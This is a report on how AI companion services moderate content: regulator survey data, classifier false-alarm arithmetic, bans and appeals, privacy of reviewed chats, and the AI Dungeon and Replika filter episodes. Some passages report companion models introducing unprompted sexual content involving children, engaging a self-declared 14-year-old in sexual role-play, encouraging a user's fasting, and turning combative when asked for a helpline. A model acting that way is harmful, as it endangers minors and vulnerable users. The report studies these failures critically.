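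eSafety withheld some details for safety reasons. Because it tested none of the answers, the favourable ones deserve some suspicion. The companies' admissions are more believable, since a company has little reason to invent a gap in its own safeguards.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with input checks for new CSEA | 100% | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Models with input checks for self-harm and pornography | 100% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
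| Models with output checks for new CSEA | 89% | 22% | 0% | 50% |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports, CSEA | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed user reports, pornography | 3,164 | 504 | No figure | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports, self-harm | 642 | 28 | No figure | 2 |

The percentages include models that eSafety would not expect a company to check, which makes Chai look worse than it was. The question about outputs did not apply to two-thirds of Chai's models, and the only relevant model without an output check was hosted by an outside partner. Chai did not check inputs for 22% of its models. The question about outputs also did not apply to the 11% of Character.AI's models whose outputs were not checked.

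Nomi's gaps were more serious. It did not check messages for self-harm or pornography on some models, including its own proprietary model. eSafety's account of Nomi's output checks is inconsistent except on CSEA. According to the main text, Nomi did not check outputs for self-harm on 17% of its models or for pornography on 33%, but according to the chart notes, those are the shares it did check.

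Character.AI's 37 safety staff consisted of 11 contracted moderators, 5 in-house moderators, 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 others. Chai's 6.5 safety staff included moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi said its seven employees all shared the work, which is understandable in such a small company but leaves nobody whose main job is to read reports.

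User report counts are hard to compare. Character.AI's three categories add up to 5,333 confirmed reports in 92 days, or about 58 a day, which 16 moderators could easily manage. It probably has far more users than the others, and it bans pornography, whereas Chai let users turn on NSFW content. All 47 of Chub AI's reports came from trusted flaggers (people or organisations with recognised expertise), and all concerned drawings. Nomi's four reports could mean its users had few problems or rarely complained.

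None of this shows how well the tools worked. eSafety asked for each tool's error rate but received little information. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi used to have figures for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations that the tool catches), but that its methods didn't produce a single error rate. This is a fair objection, because one error rate can hide a very large number of false alarms.

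### Why most flags can be wrong

When rule-breaking messages are rare, even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical service that handles 10 million messages, 10,000 (0.1%) break the rules. If the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 9,500 messages correctly and 99,900 incorrectly.

The classifier correctly flags 9,500 messages and misses 500. The other 9,990,000 messages are harmless, and it flags 99,900 of them. That makes 109,400 flags, of which only 8.7% are right. In general,

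precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of messages that break the rules, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags.

If Character.AI's 16 moderators split these flags evenly, each would review about 6,840. At one minute per flag, which is quick for a scene from a long role-play, each would need 114 hours, or about 14 eight-hour days.

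Ten million messages is also less than a day's traffic on that service. Half of the 1,468 most popular characters in the dataset that Kieserman and colleagues collected had each taken part in at least 28.8 million exchanges, for a total of more than 21 billion. That averages more than 12 million exchanges a day since the company's founding in 2021, for those 734 characters alone. With a classifier like the one in the example, moderators could review only a small sample of the flags.

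Catching all 10,000 violations would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% of harmless messages would raise that share to 49%. The usual way to cut wrong flags is to flag only messages with higher scores, but the classifier then misses more violations.

The operator can also have a language model check the 109,400 flags before moderators see them. If the model keeps 90% of the correct flags and rejects 95% of the wrong ones, moderators receive 8,550 real violations and 4,995 false alarms, so 63% of the flags they review are correct. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the language model may mistake some of the same fictional dialogue for violations as the classifier did.

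Without human review, the operator has to let the software act alone. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages has a 63% chance of interrupting a user at least once over 100 harmless messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This may help explain why so many of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study complained about filters interrupting their stories.

The problem is worst for the rarest and most serious messages. If one message in 100,000 reveals a real plan for suicide, 10 million messages will include 100 of them. The same classifier would flag 95 of those along with almost 100,000 other messages, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. That is accurate enough for deciding who sees a helpline number, since a user who sees one needlessly loses only a few seconds, but not nearly accurate enough for deciding whose account to close.

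### Forbidden characters

A character definition is fixed text, so it is easier to check than a conversation. Even so, forbidden characters have often stayed on these services for months.

Character.AI checks what creators enter for keywords, but Kieserman and colleagues found a character described as a "pedophile", a word the check should easily have caught. They reported the character, and it was still there several months later.

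The suicide-themed characters that Futurism found in 2024 would also have been easy to spot. One had 1.5 million chats. Its profile offered support to people with suicidal thoughts, but its opening message placed the user on the edge of a bridge, considering whether to step off. Another claimed to specialise in crisis intervention but became combative when the tester asked for a helpline. Dupré found no evidence that experts had developed any of them. Creators write the opening messages, so a moderator could have found the bridge scene without reading private chats.

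Character.AI later seemed to restrict the word "suicide" in profiles, but Dupré could still continue old conversations and start new ones with some of the existing characters. A predatory character that Futurism had flagged to the company also remained online, with more than 80,000 conversations. New rules don't help much if the operator applies them only to new characters, so it needs to rescan its whole catalogue whenever a rule changes.

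For *Character Flaws*, the widest survey of such characters, the network analysis company Graphika used search terms to look for harmful characters active on 31 January 2025 on Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. It found more than 10,000 that presented sexualised minors or offered role-play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, where creators had openly labelled 7,140 as sexualised female minors and about 4,000 more as underage characters for explicit or implied abuse scenarios. The other four platforms together had just over 100. Violent extremist and hateful characters were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform.

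These figures are minimums because they count only characters that a search could find. They also partly measure how openly creators label their work, so a platform that removes an obvious label but keeps the character will have a lower count. Graphika's analysts did not talk to the sexualised characters, so the count doesn't show what the models would have written. They did talk to some of the characters that promote eating disorders, and when an analyst told one about a fast, it replied enthusiastically that it was fasting too.

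The difference between Chub AI and the rest is still far too large for labelling alone to explain. Chub AI had only 47 confirmed reports about CSEA in the third quarter of 2025, compared with more than 10,000 characters found that January. However, the reports were about drawings, and the company may have removed some of the characters by then.

One of the scenarios that Graphika found on JanitorAI had 4.5 million chats, so moderators who started with the most popular characters would probably have found it early. Kieserman and colleagues cite a total of 18 million characters on Character.AI. At a minute each, 16 moderators would need more than nine years to read them all, but they could spend five minutes on each of the 1,468 most popular ones in a single working day.

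An operator can also make a doubtful character harder to find instead of deleting it. Chai told eSafety that it removed characters from its public feed and default search when its classifiers flagged them as inappropriate for children. This suits characters that are acceptable for adults, provided the operator knows which users are adults. Nomi blocked certain keywords and descriptions to stop users from creating companions that appeared to be children.

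### The privacy of monitored chats

Checking a private chat may expose a user's sexual fantasies or suicidal thoughts, whereas checking a public character reveals only what its creator has already published. Many users don't expect anyone to read their private chats, especially if a therapist character has promised them confidentiality.

Automatic checks are less intrusive than human review, since a filter can scan a message without keeping a record of the result. A human reviewer may remember what the user wrote and learn their name. AI Dungeon's players objected strongly in 2021 when they learned that staff could read private stories that a filter had flagged. But if no one ever reads the chats, an operator has no good way to discover its software's mistakes, including those that block innocent users.

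One compromise is to let human reviewers read only flagged passages, with names removed, and to ask the user's permission when the purpose is to improve the software rather than handle an emergency. Anonymizing the passages is difficult because users tell companions where they work, whom they married and what they are afraid of. At a precision of 8.7%, about eleven of every twelve flagged passages would come from users who had done nothing wrong.

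Monitoring also creates new records about people. Character.AI promised stronger oversight of conversations earlier in 2026, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. By November, the company was preparing to sell its platform and the stored chats in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) lists the data a buyer would acquire with each chat, including the user's profile and IP address. For users the company had flagged, the data also included a risk score, presumably created to keep people safe.

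Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that under the proposed terms the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on. Character.AI had told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money. Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that the court appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale.

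On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer, arguing that the new owner will run the service and users need their histories to continue. It also says the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer, which meets one of the attorneys general's main demands. The buyer says it is committed to the company's existing privacy standards, but this general commitment is weaker than the binding conditions the states wanted. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

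Adults' risk scores are a problem even if the buyer behaves well. A novelist who writes about suicide and a person who is planning it could have similar scores, and a new owner could not tell them apart from the scores alone. Deleting a score once a moderator has cleared the user would reduce the danger, but it would also make slowly developing patterns harder to notice.

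## What happens to a user after a breach

The mildest response to forbidden content is to block a single message, and the most severe is to report the user to the police. In between, an operator can issue a warning, suspend the account for a fixed time, delete a character or close the account permanently. It can also show the user a helpline number. This often depends on the same filters, though it is not a penalty.

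### From a blocked message to a ban

Software can take the milder steps automatically. For example, Character.AI's filter blocks a reply and displays a warning. ConductAtlas also lists an automatic 24-hour suspension from chat when a conversation on Character.AI breaks the guidelines, but this is uncertain. The claim comes from a machine-written summary that no person checked, and ConductAtlas has withdrawn its quotations from the contract because it could not find them in its stored copies.

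The more severe steps are better documented. ConductAtlas' *Law Enforcement Referral and Permanent Ban* quotes Character.AI's May 2026 guidelines, under which the company may remove content, issue warnings or suspend accounts. In "serious cases" it may ban users permanently or report them to law enforcement. The guidelines don't define a serious case, so the company decides what counts as one.

JanitorAI bases its response on the severity, frequency or intent of the breach. It can delete a character without warning, and it can restrict an account or close it permanently without notice. Some violations lead straight to closure.

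A helpline number needs a much looser trigger than a ban, because mentioning suicide usually breaks no rule.

### How four companies responded

Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi told eSafety how they responded to breaches between July and September 2025. In the table, "known" CSEA is material that investigators have confirmed and added to a database, and "new" CSEA is all other CSEA material.

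| What the company found | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSEA in a user's message | No ban or suspension for new CSEA unless it also appeared in the reply | A separate model refused to engage | For images: removed them, warned the user that the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account | Told users to stop; suspended repeat offenders for seven days |
| CSEA it could report to the authorities | Reported known CSEA in messages, but not new CSEA | Mentioned no reports | Reported images | Mentioned no reports |
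| Self-harm in a user's message | Directed the user to help | Did not direct the user to help, according to eSafety | Did not look for it | Did not direct the user to help |
| A user below the minimum age | Permanent ban or suspension | No action | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |

eSafety wants "swift and decisive action" against both unlawful material and the user responsible. It said that Nomi's seven-day suspension was not an appropriate response to repeated requests for CSEA. A suspension may discourage someone who is testing the limits, but a person with a sexual interest in children can simply wait a week, and nobody outside the company learns of the attempts. Nomi did save details of flagged image prompts for its testers, which could improve its filters but doesn't address the danger the user may pose.

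Under Character.AI's approach, if two users sent the same request and the model refused one but complied with the other, only the user whose request it fulfilled risked losing their account. The reply can show how the model understood an ambiguous message, so there is some reason to wait for it. But an explicit request for CSEA is clear evidence of what the user wanted, even if the model refuses.

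Chub AI had the harshest penalty of the four, but it applied to images. Its keyword list for written requests covered only some of its models, so many users probably had little reason to expect the penalty.

eSafety objected that a self-harm filter should also alert the service when a user may be at risk, so that the service can offer support. When users requested images that might show self-harm, Nomi told them to stop, which reprimands someone in distress without offering help. Character.AI directed users to help for both self-harm and eating disorders.

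### Reports to NCMEC

US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC then passes reports to the police.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, about 170,000 of them from the public and the rest from companies. More than 182,000 involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate abuse material with AI. (That figure leaves out 1.1 million reports from Amazon about material in AI training data.)

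A company's report may contain too little information for anyone to investigate. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is one of twelve companies that NCMEC names for poor reports. Each filed at least 100 reports in 2025, and more than half of them lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place. The industry-wide share was just over 10%. NCMEC can still make such a report available to federal law enforcement, but it can't refer the case to a local agency. In early 2026, NCMEC noted significant improvements at three of the twelve companies, not including Character Technologies.

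Character.AI probably could have done better. The data in its bankruptcy sale includes users' IP addresses, which usually give at least a rough location.

The gaps in what companies report may partly reflect differences in national law. Australia's definition of CSEA includes text, while US law on child sexual abuse material concerns images and video. A written role-play can therefore be unlawful in Australia without clearly triggering the US duty to report. But companies can report more than the law requires. OpenAI reports both uploads of abuse material and requests for it, according to TechStory's *OpenAI Reports Record Surge in Child Exploitation Flags for 2025*.

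If companies reported every flagged conversation to NCMEC, the many false alarms from fiction would make urgent reports harder to find. In 2025, NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. A mistaken report could also send police to the home of someone who had only written a story. For both reasons, a person should read the surrounding conversation before the company sends a report based on text alone.

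### Age as a term of the contract

A minimum age is one of the few terms of service that need no interpretation, but an operator can't enforce it without knowing its users' ages. The limit varies by country. Character.AI's terms set it at 13 in most places, while guidance for schools and parents on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, gives it as 16.

In 2025, the four companies relied on app store ratings and users' stated ages, which did little to keep children out. Apple's age check, for example, worked only if a parent had turned on parental controls. In eSafety's survey, 2% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app intended for adults. Chai did nothing about users it found to be under its minimum age.

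Common Sense Media tested several services, including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, with specialists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. The resulting paper, *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), reports that testers easily got around age gates and terms-of-service restrictions on teenagers. They also got around the extra safeguards on Character.AI's teen accounts.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that Character.AI refused many typed requests from teen accounts, but some testers found that the safeguards seemed to disappear when they switched to voice. In one voice conversation, a character was willing to engage in sexual role-play with a tester who had said they were 14 and was using an account set up to match. Stricter age checks would not have prevented this, because the account already appeared to belong to a teenager. The service also saved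 transcripts of these voice chats, so the company could have run its text filters on them.

These tests show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they failed for ordinary teenagers. The tests also predate Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s and introduce age checks. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025), the system first estimates a user's age from login information, activity on the platform and signals from other companies. Some users must then show identification to Persona, an outside verification firm, which deletes the documents after a week. Character.AI said it would never have direct access to the documents. The company told eSafety that it introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026.

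Estimating age from behaviour spares most adults from handing over a passport, but it is sometimes wrong. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb reported that many adults had been warned that they would lose access to chat. One was an 18-year-old paying subscriber. Another could not find the page for proving their age, so they had no way to correct the error.

Other companies restricted access instead. Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March 2026, Australians could no longer chat for free. A subscription probably deters some children, but a teenager with a bank card can pay for one. Chub AI blocked Australia entirely from 1 October 2025. Before that, Australians who searched for some companions saw a message saying that the law restricted the content and that they should "use a VPN", software that can disguise a user's location and so evade the company's own restriction.

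At Character.AI, these age decisions now also affect which users keep their conversations, because the sale excludes the accounts of under-18s. The company expects the sale to close around 31 December if the court approves it, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The exclusion presumably depends on the ages in the company's records. If so, an adult the system wrongly treats as a minor could lose years of chats, and the chats of a child who passed as an adult would go to the buyer.

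### Reasons and appeals

On JanitorAI, a banned user can file a support ticket with a username or profile link. The form allows an appeal message "if you know why you were banned", according to JanitorAI's *My account was banned*. Customer support reviews the appeal once. If it rejects the appeal, the decision is final and staff close further tickets without a reply.

The company's help page also describes two problems that users often mistake for bans. One is an access error from Cloudflare, whose internet services JanitorAI uses, and the other appears when users block a tag that is on their own characters. If users can't tell whether they have been moderated, the company should probably send clearer notices.

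Other services offer little more explanation. In *Why did my account get banned?*, Latitude, which makes AI Dungeon, tells users who don't understand a ban to email support with details such as its date and time. Inflection AI's *My account is suspended* advises users of Pi, a conversational assistant that some people use as a companion, to avoid "sensitive, harmful, or inappropriate topics". That is poor advice for someone who uses the chatbot to talk about a bereavement. ConductAtlas points out that Character.AI's clause on bans and police reports describes no appeal. By comparison, Anthropic, which makes the general assistant Claude, lets banned users log in to reach an appeal form.

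The European Commission reports that large online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal systems under the EU's Digital Services Act, or almost 50 million decisions. The error rate for all moderation decisions may be different, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. But the reversals are still a strong reason not to treat the first decision as final.

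Companion services appear not to publish comparable figures. The nearest evidence is indirect. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, put 847 posts, about a quarter of one set, in a category covering platform rules and moderation. That category includes bans but also censorship, role-play restrictions and model changes, so the count doesn't show how many users lost accounts or how many deserved to.

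Some individual cases come from users of general assistants. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a computer science student describes losing access to ChatGPT in June 2026, along with study notes and research discussions. The student believed a fault had caused the suspension and had also affected other users, some of whom had received emails admitting a mistake. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, another forum thread, a user locked out without warning could not check whether somebody else had taken over the account. Nobody has verified either story, but both show how hard it is to contest a ban without access to the evidence.

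An outside reviewer can also have difficulty judging a breach, because without the conversation they can't tell whether the user requested a forbidden scene or the model introduced it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from a body that settles disputes between users and social platforms, says that in the vast majority of suspension cases the platforms could not or would not supply the content. A companion service would have to hand over part of a private chat, so asking the user's permission first would be reasonable.

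### Losing the companion

A ban from a companion service can remove the companion itself, along with the record of everything the user told it, whereas the friends a user may lose contact with after a social network ban still exist.

The best evidence on such losses comes from changes that affected many users at once. In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues compiled 30 cases in which a company shut down, restricted or altered a companion. For 19 of them, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They compared these with posts from three other Reddit communities, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for unrelated trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately after the changes. Several increases were larger when the company had removed or severely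 restricted the features that sustained the relationship.

These results describe communities rather than individuals, and they measure suicidal expression, not suicide attempts. The researchers included changes short of a complete loss of access only if users had objected publicly, which made them more likely to find distress. They did not study individual bans. A banned user may be worse off than someone in a general shutdown, since nobody else is losing the same companion that day, or may be less attached to it than the people who post on these forums.

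Warning users in advance seems to help. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they knew an immersive AI interaction was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached. An operator can't always give notice, because a user seeking CSEA material could use the time to make more of it or delete evidence. That risk doesn't justify ending a two-year companionship without warning when the breach is a badly tagged character.

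An operator could also stop a user from chatting but let her download her lawful conversations and the companion's settings. She would keep a record of the relationship but might not be able to recreate the companion elsewhere. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, found that users recognised a character partly by its wording, emojis and punctuation. Another service with a different model might use the same settings and still produce a character she doesn't recognise.

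### When the model wrote the forbidden text

A ban can keep a persistent offender away, at least until they open another account, but it doesn't correct the model. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a participant complained that her companion turned every topic into something sexual. If a filter had flagged those conversations and the operator had suspended her, she would have lost access because of the companion's behaviour, which she disliked.

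Before penalising anyone, the operator needs to find out where the prohibited text came from. If the user asked for it, a warning or ban makes sense. If the character definition invited it, the operator can remove the character and take action against its creator. If neither did, the operator has to correct the model or its filters, and may owe the user an apology.

Responsibility for a breach is often shared between the user and the model. A user might begin an ordinary romance, the model might make it violent, and the user might then continue. A single flagged reply wouldn't show that sequence, so a moderator would have to read back to where the scene changed. For a minor breach, it may be fairer to block the reply and redirect the story than to spend time deciding who was to blame.

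Penalties can also make the model's faults harder to find. Operators depend on users to report bad replies, but a report draws attention to the whole conversation, including the user's own messages. A user who fears losing a companion over something the companion wrote is likely to delete the message rather than report it. An operator could reduce that fear by promising not to penalise users for replies that they report and did not request, except for CSEA that they sought.

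## How the two kinds of enforcement compare

An operator that wants its companions to stop writing a certain kind of scene can retrain the model, put a filter between the model and the user, or have people read the chats afterwards. Retraining is a built-in safeguard, and reading chats is monitoring. A filter falls between the two because it is technically monitoring but can feel to the user like a change in the companion.

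| | Built-in safeguard | Inline filter | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and while the model writes | Before the model or user receives the text | After the user has read the reply |
| Who bears the burden | All users, if the companion becomes more cautious | Users whose harmless text it blocks | Users whose chats people read, and the people who read them |
| Privacy | No inspection of live chats, though training may use old ones | Software scans every message | People or software read stored chats |
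| Cost per message | Almost nothing after training | Small, plus the cost of any replacement reply | High if a person reads it |
| Speed of change | Minutes for a system prompt, often weeks for retraining | Minutes for a keyword, longer for a classifier | As soon as staff have new instructions |
| Context | As much of the chat as the model receives | Often one message or a few | The whole chat, if the reviewer may open it |
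| Outside checking | By testing the replies | By testing, which is easier when blocks are visible | Only with the operator's records |

Staff time is the biggest cost difference between the two. Suppose a moderator earns $18 an hour and spends a minute on each message. Reviewing 10 million messages would then cost $3 million, or 30 cents each. Services can therefore afford human review for only a small selection of chats, usually those that software has flagged.

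The model normally receives more of the conversation than a filter does, but a long, sympathetic conversation can lead it to give a dangerous reply, as in the antidepressant test. A filter that scores each reply separately isn't influenced by the earlier conversation, but it also lacks the context that makes the reply dangerous.

Outsiders can test what a service writes, but they often can't tell which part of it produced the result. In *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, AI Dungeon's developer, Latitude, gives players a rough guide. Latitude says that a pop-up comes from the filter, and that a player who thinks it is a mistake can press a button and carry on. A line in the story such as "I'm sorry, but I can't continue" comes from the model's training, and asking for another reply usually gets rid of it.

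### AI Dungeon in 2021

AI Dungeon is a game rather than a companion service, but its players also write long, private role-plays with a language model. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 and in July 2020 added GPT-3, a much more capable model that OpenAI supplied and controlled. OpenAI required most of its customers to filter profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

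From the game's early months, players noticed that it sometimes introduced sex unprompted or wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that safe mode improved the erotic writing, because the game used more analogies and euphemisms.

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of what prompted the stricter filter. OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 its new monitoring system revealed players typing words that led the game to generate sexual stories about children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that it discovered early that year that players were publishing such stories, and that it approached OpenAI itself. It agreed with OpenAI's decision to ban the material but had very little time to comply. It could build its own filter or adopt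 OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence between adults, and it feared a shutdown if it did neither.

Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling players. Some saw only the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", Utah Business reports, and speculation about censorship spread before the company explained the change in a blog post the next day.

The filter reacted to obviously harmless text, such as a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* includes two more examples from one player. A story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle triggered the filter just after a swear word, and in another story the filter kept a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Players also posted examples that the filter should have caught but had missed. Making it more or less sensitive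 would therefore have reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other.

Many players were more upset about the human review. Latitude said that its staff would read flagged stories, including private ones, to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Staff would stop reading if the flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, they "may look at the user's other stories". Nick Walton, the chief executive, told Vice that this affected very few cases. But a player who downloaded stories through a security flaw found words suggesting explicit sex in 31% of a sample of 188,000, so a great many people had stories they would not want a stranger to read.

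One player had used the game to work through an experience of child sexual abuse, and compared the change to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom. A filter for sexual content about children is especially likely to flag stories like this player's, because software can't easily tell a survivor's story from one that glorifies abuse. The obvious remedy is to have a person read the story, but this player objected to that.

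The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, dropped to 2.6. Utah Business reported that within days of the announcement, more than 6,000 people had joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a new competitor that didn't use OpenAI's models. Some players said they accepted a ban on sexual content about children but expected Latitude to extend it to other subjects.

Some of the prohibited text came from the model itself. Players found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune it. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data. By then the company had banned people for text they hadn't written, and its first filters had automatically banned others by mistake. Latitude had used monitoring to correct its players when much of the fault was in the model, and a better filter would not have fixed that.

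The privacy fears also proved justified, though the leak did not come from Latitude's staff. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* explains that on 27 May the company learned that somebody had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. OpenAI traced them to one contractor, who was labelling examples to help it detect sexual text about children. OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge, so players who trusted Latitude's moderators were still exposed to reviewers they had never heard of. (This was separate from the security flaw, although Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* notes that people often treat the two as one incident.)

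Latitude ended manual review in August 2021. It also agreed with OpenAI to send any request that triggered OpenAI's filter to one of Latitude's own models, so the player could continue. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) notes that these models were slower.

The current system relies much more on the inline filter. For each message the game drafts several replies, and if one fails the filter, the player gets another, according to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*. In private play the filter covers only the sexual exploitation of children, and triggering it has no consequences for the player. Staff read private text only with the player's permission, as Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* explains. Moderators still oversee published stories and can restrict a creator's right to publish or, in the worst cases, close the account.

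This protects innocent players very well, but someone who requests child abuse scenes every night faces no penalty, and the company's staff may never find out. eSafety considered Nomi's seven-day suspension too weak for repeated requests of this kind, so it is unlikely to approve of no penalty.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

In early 2023, Replika's paying users could have sexual conversations with their companions, and roughly half of all users had chosen a romantic relationship. The company had encouraged this. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes advertisements from late 2022 that promised "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". By January, the press was reporting that companions were making unwanted sexual advances to users.

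On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against Luka, the company that runs Replika (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). The Garante objected that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Replika did not block users who said they were children, and it gave them plainly unsuitable replies. Its privacy policy also failed to explain how Luka used children's data. The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately and to report within 20 days what it had done in response.

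The order did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play for anyone. Luka complied by blocking access from Italy. But in the same few days, users around the world found that companions that had eagerly responded to sexual messages now changed the subject, often abruptly. Luka had given no notice. Some users reported that the filter also interrupted affectionate conversations with nothing erotic in them, and others thought their companions had become duller in general.

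Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, said the filters had been in preparation long before the order and had nothing to do with it, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the order. The timing makes it hard to believe that the order had no influence, but the complaints about harassment had already given Luka a good reason to act. Kuyda also said that Luka had never intended Replika for erotic role-play, which is hard to reconcile with the advertisements. In July she justified the change to Fortune (2023) by saying that it made the chatbots safe and commercially acceptable for most users.

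On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, including erotic role-play. New users did not get this option. For Italy, Luka proposed a free version and a paid version with romance but no sex. In June, the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions, listed in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). They included an age check at registration, a delay before a rejected user could enter a new date of birth, and a way to report inappropriate replies. None concerned sexual conversations between adults and their companions. (The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025, as Garante privacy's *AI* (2025) announces.)

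### How Luka made the change

The evidence suggests that Luka used an inline filter. Kuyda confirmed that Luka had introduced new filters, and a representative told PC Gamer that the company had found and fixed bugs after rolling out "the more robust filters system". In May 2023, Luka told the Garante that some of its filters scanned for keywords, phrases and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder, and prompted the model to respond suitably, for instance by changing the subject. Users who mentioned sex also saw the chatbot change the subject.

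However, Luka did not tell the Garante which mechanism had removed erotic role-play. Retraining may have contributed, since the company said it had also trained its models to avoid inappropriate content. Luka was also moving to a more advanced conversation model at about the same time, which could explain why some users noticed a decline in ordinary conversation. A filter best explains the sudden change of subject, but users may have been reacting to both a filter and the new model.

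The two services also presented their filters differently. AI Dungeon showed players an error message, which was annoying but clearly came from the software. On Replika, the companion appeared to reject the user. An error message would probably have been kinder to users who regarded the companion as a partner.

### What researchers found about users' grief

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. They compared the 3,072 posts written before 3 February with the 9,721 written from then on, using software to classify their tone and a list of phrases to find mentions of mental health.

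| Reddit posts | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way in early 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the rise. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and 40 linked it to losing the companion entirely.

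*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the fivefold rise in the share of posts about mental health as part of the first causal evidence that changes to an app can harm users' mental health. De Freitas and colleagues, however, acknowledge that the Reddit comparison can't establish causation. Upset people had more reason to post, and the 63 posts are fewer than one in 150. The refund figures are less surprising but based on far more posts.

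To get causal evidence, the researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each participant imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in deep conversation. Some also read that they could return to the original. Participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn. Without the option to go back, the average was 8 when nothing had changed and 51 when the companion turned cold. The option lowered the average for a cold companion to 39 but raised it to 16 for an unchanged one, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

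These ratings concern an imaginary update, so they can't show how long real grief lasts. But other results suggest that the attachment was real. In a survey of 101 Replika users from Reddit, respondents felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. When 120 users imagined various losses, they expected to mourn their Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favourite game character (55) but less than a pet (75). Both samples came from fan communities, where the most attached users are likely to gather.

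Earlier research may help explain why these feelings are so strong. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021. Users felt that their Replika had its own needs and emotions, and that they had to look after them. Such a user could well see a filter as something the company had done to their companion, which fits the many posts calling the companions "lobotomized".

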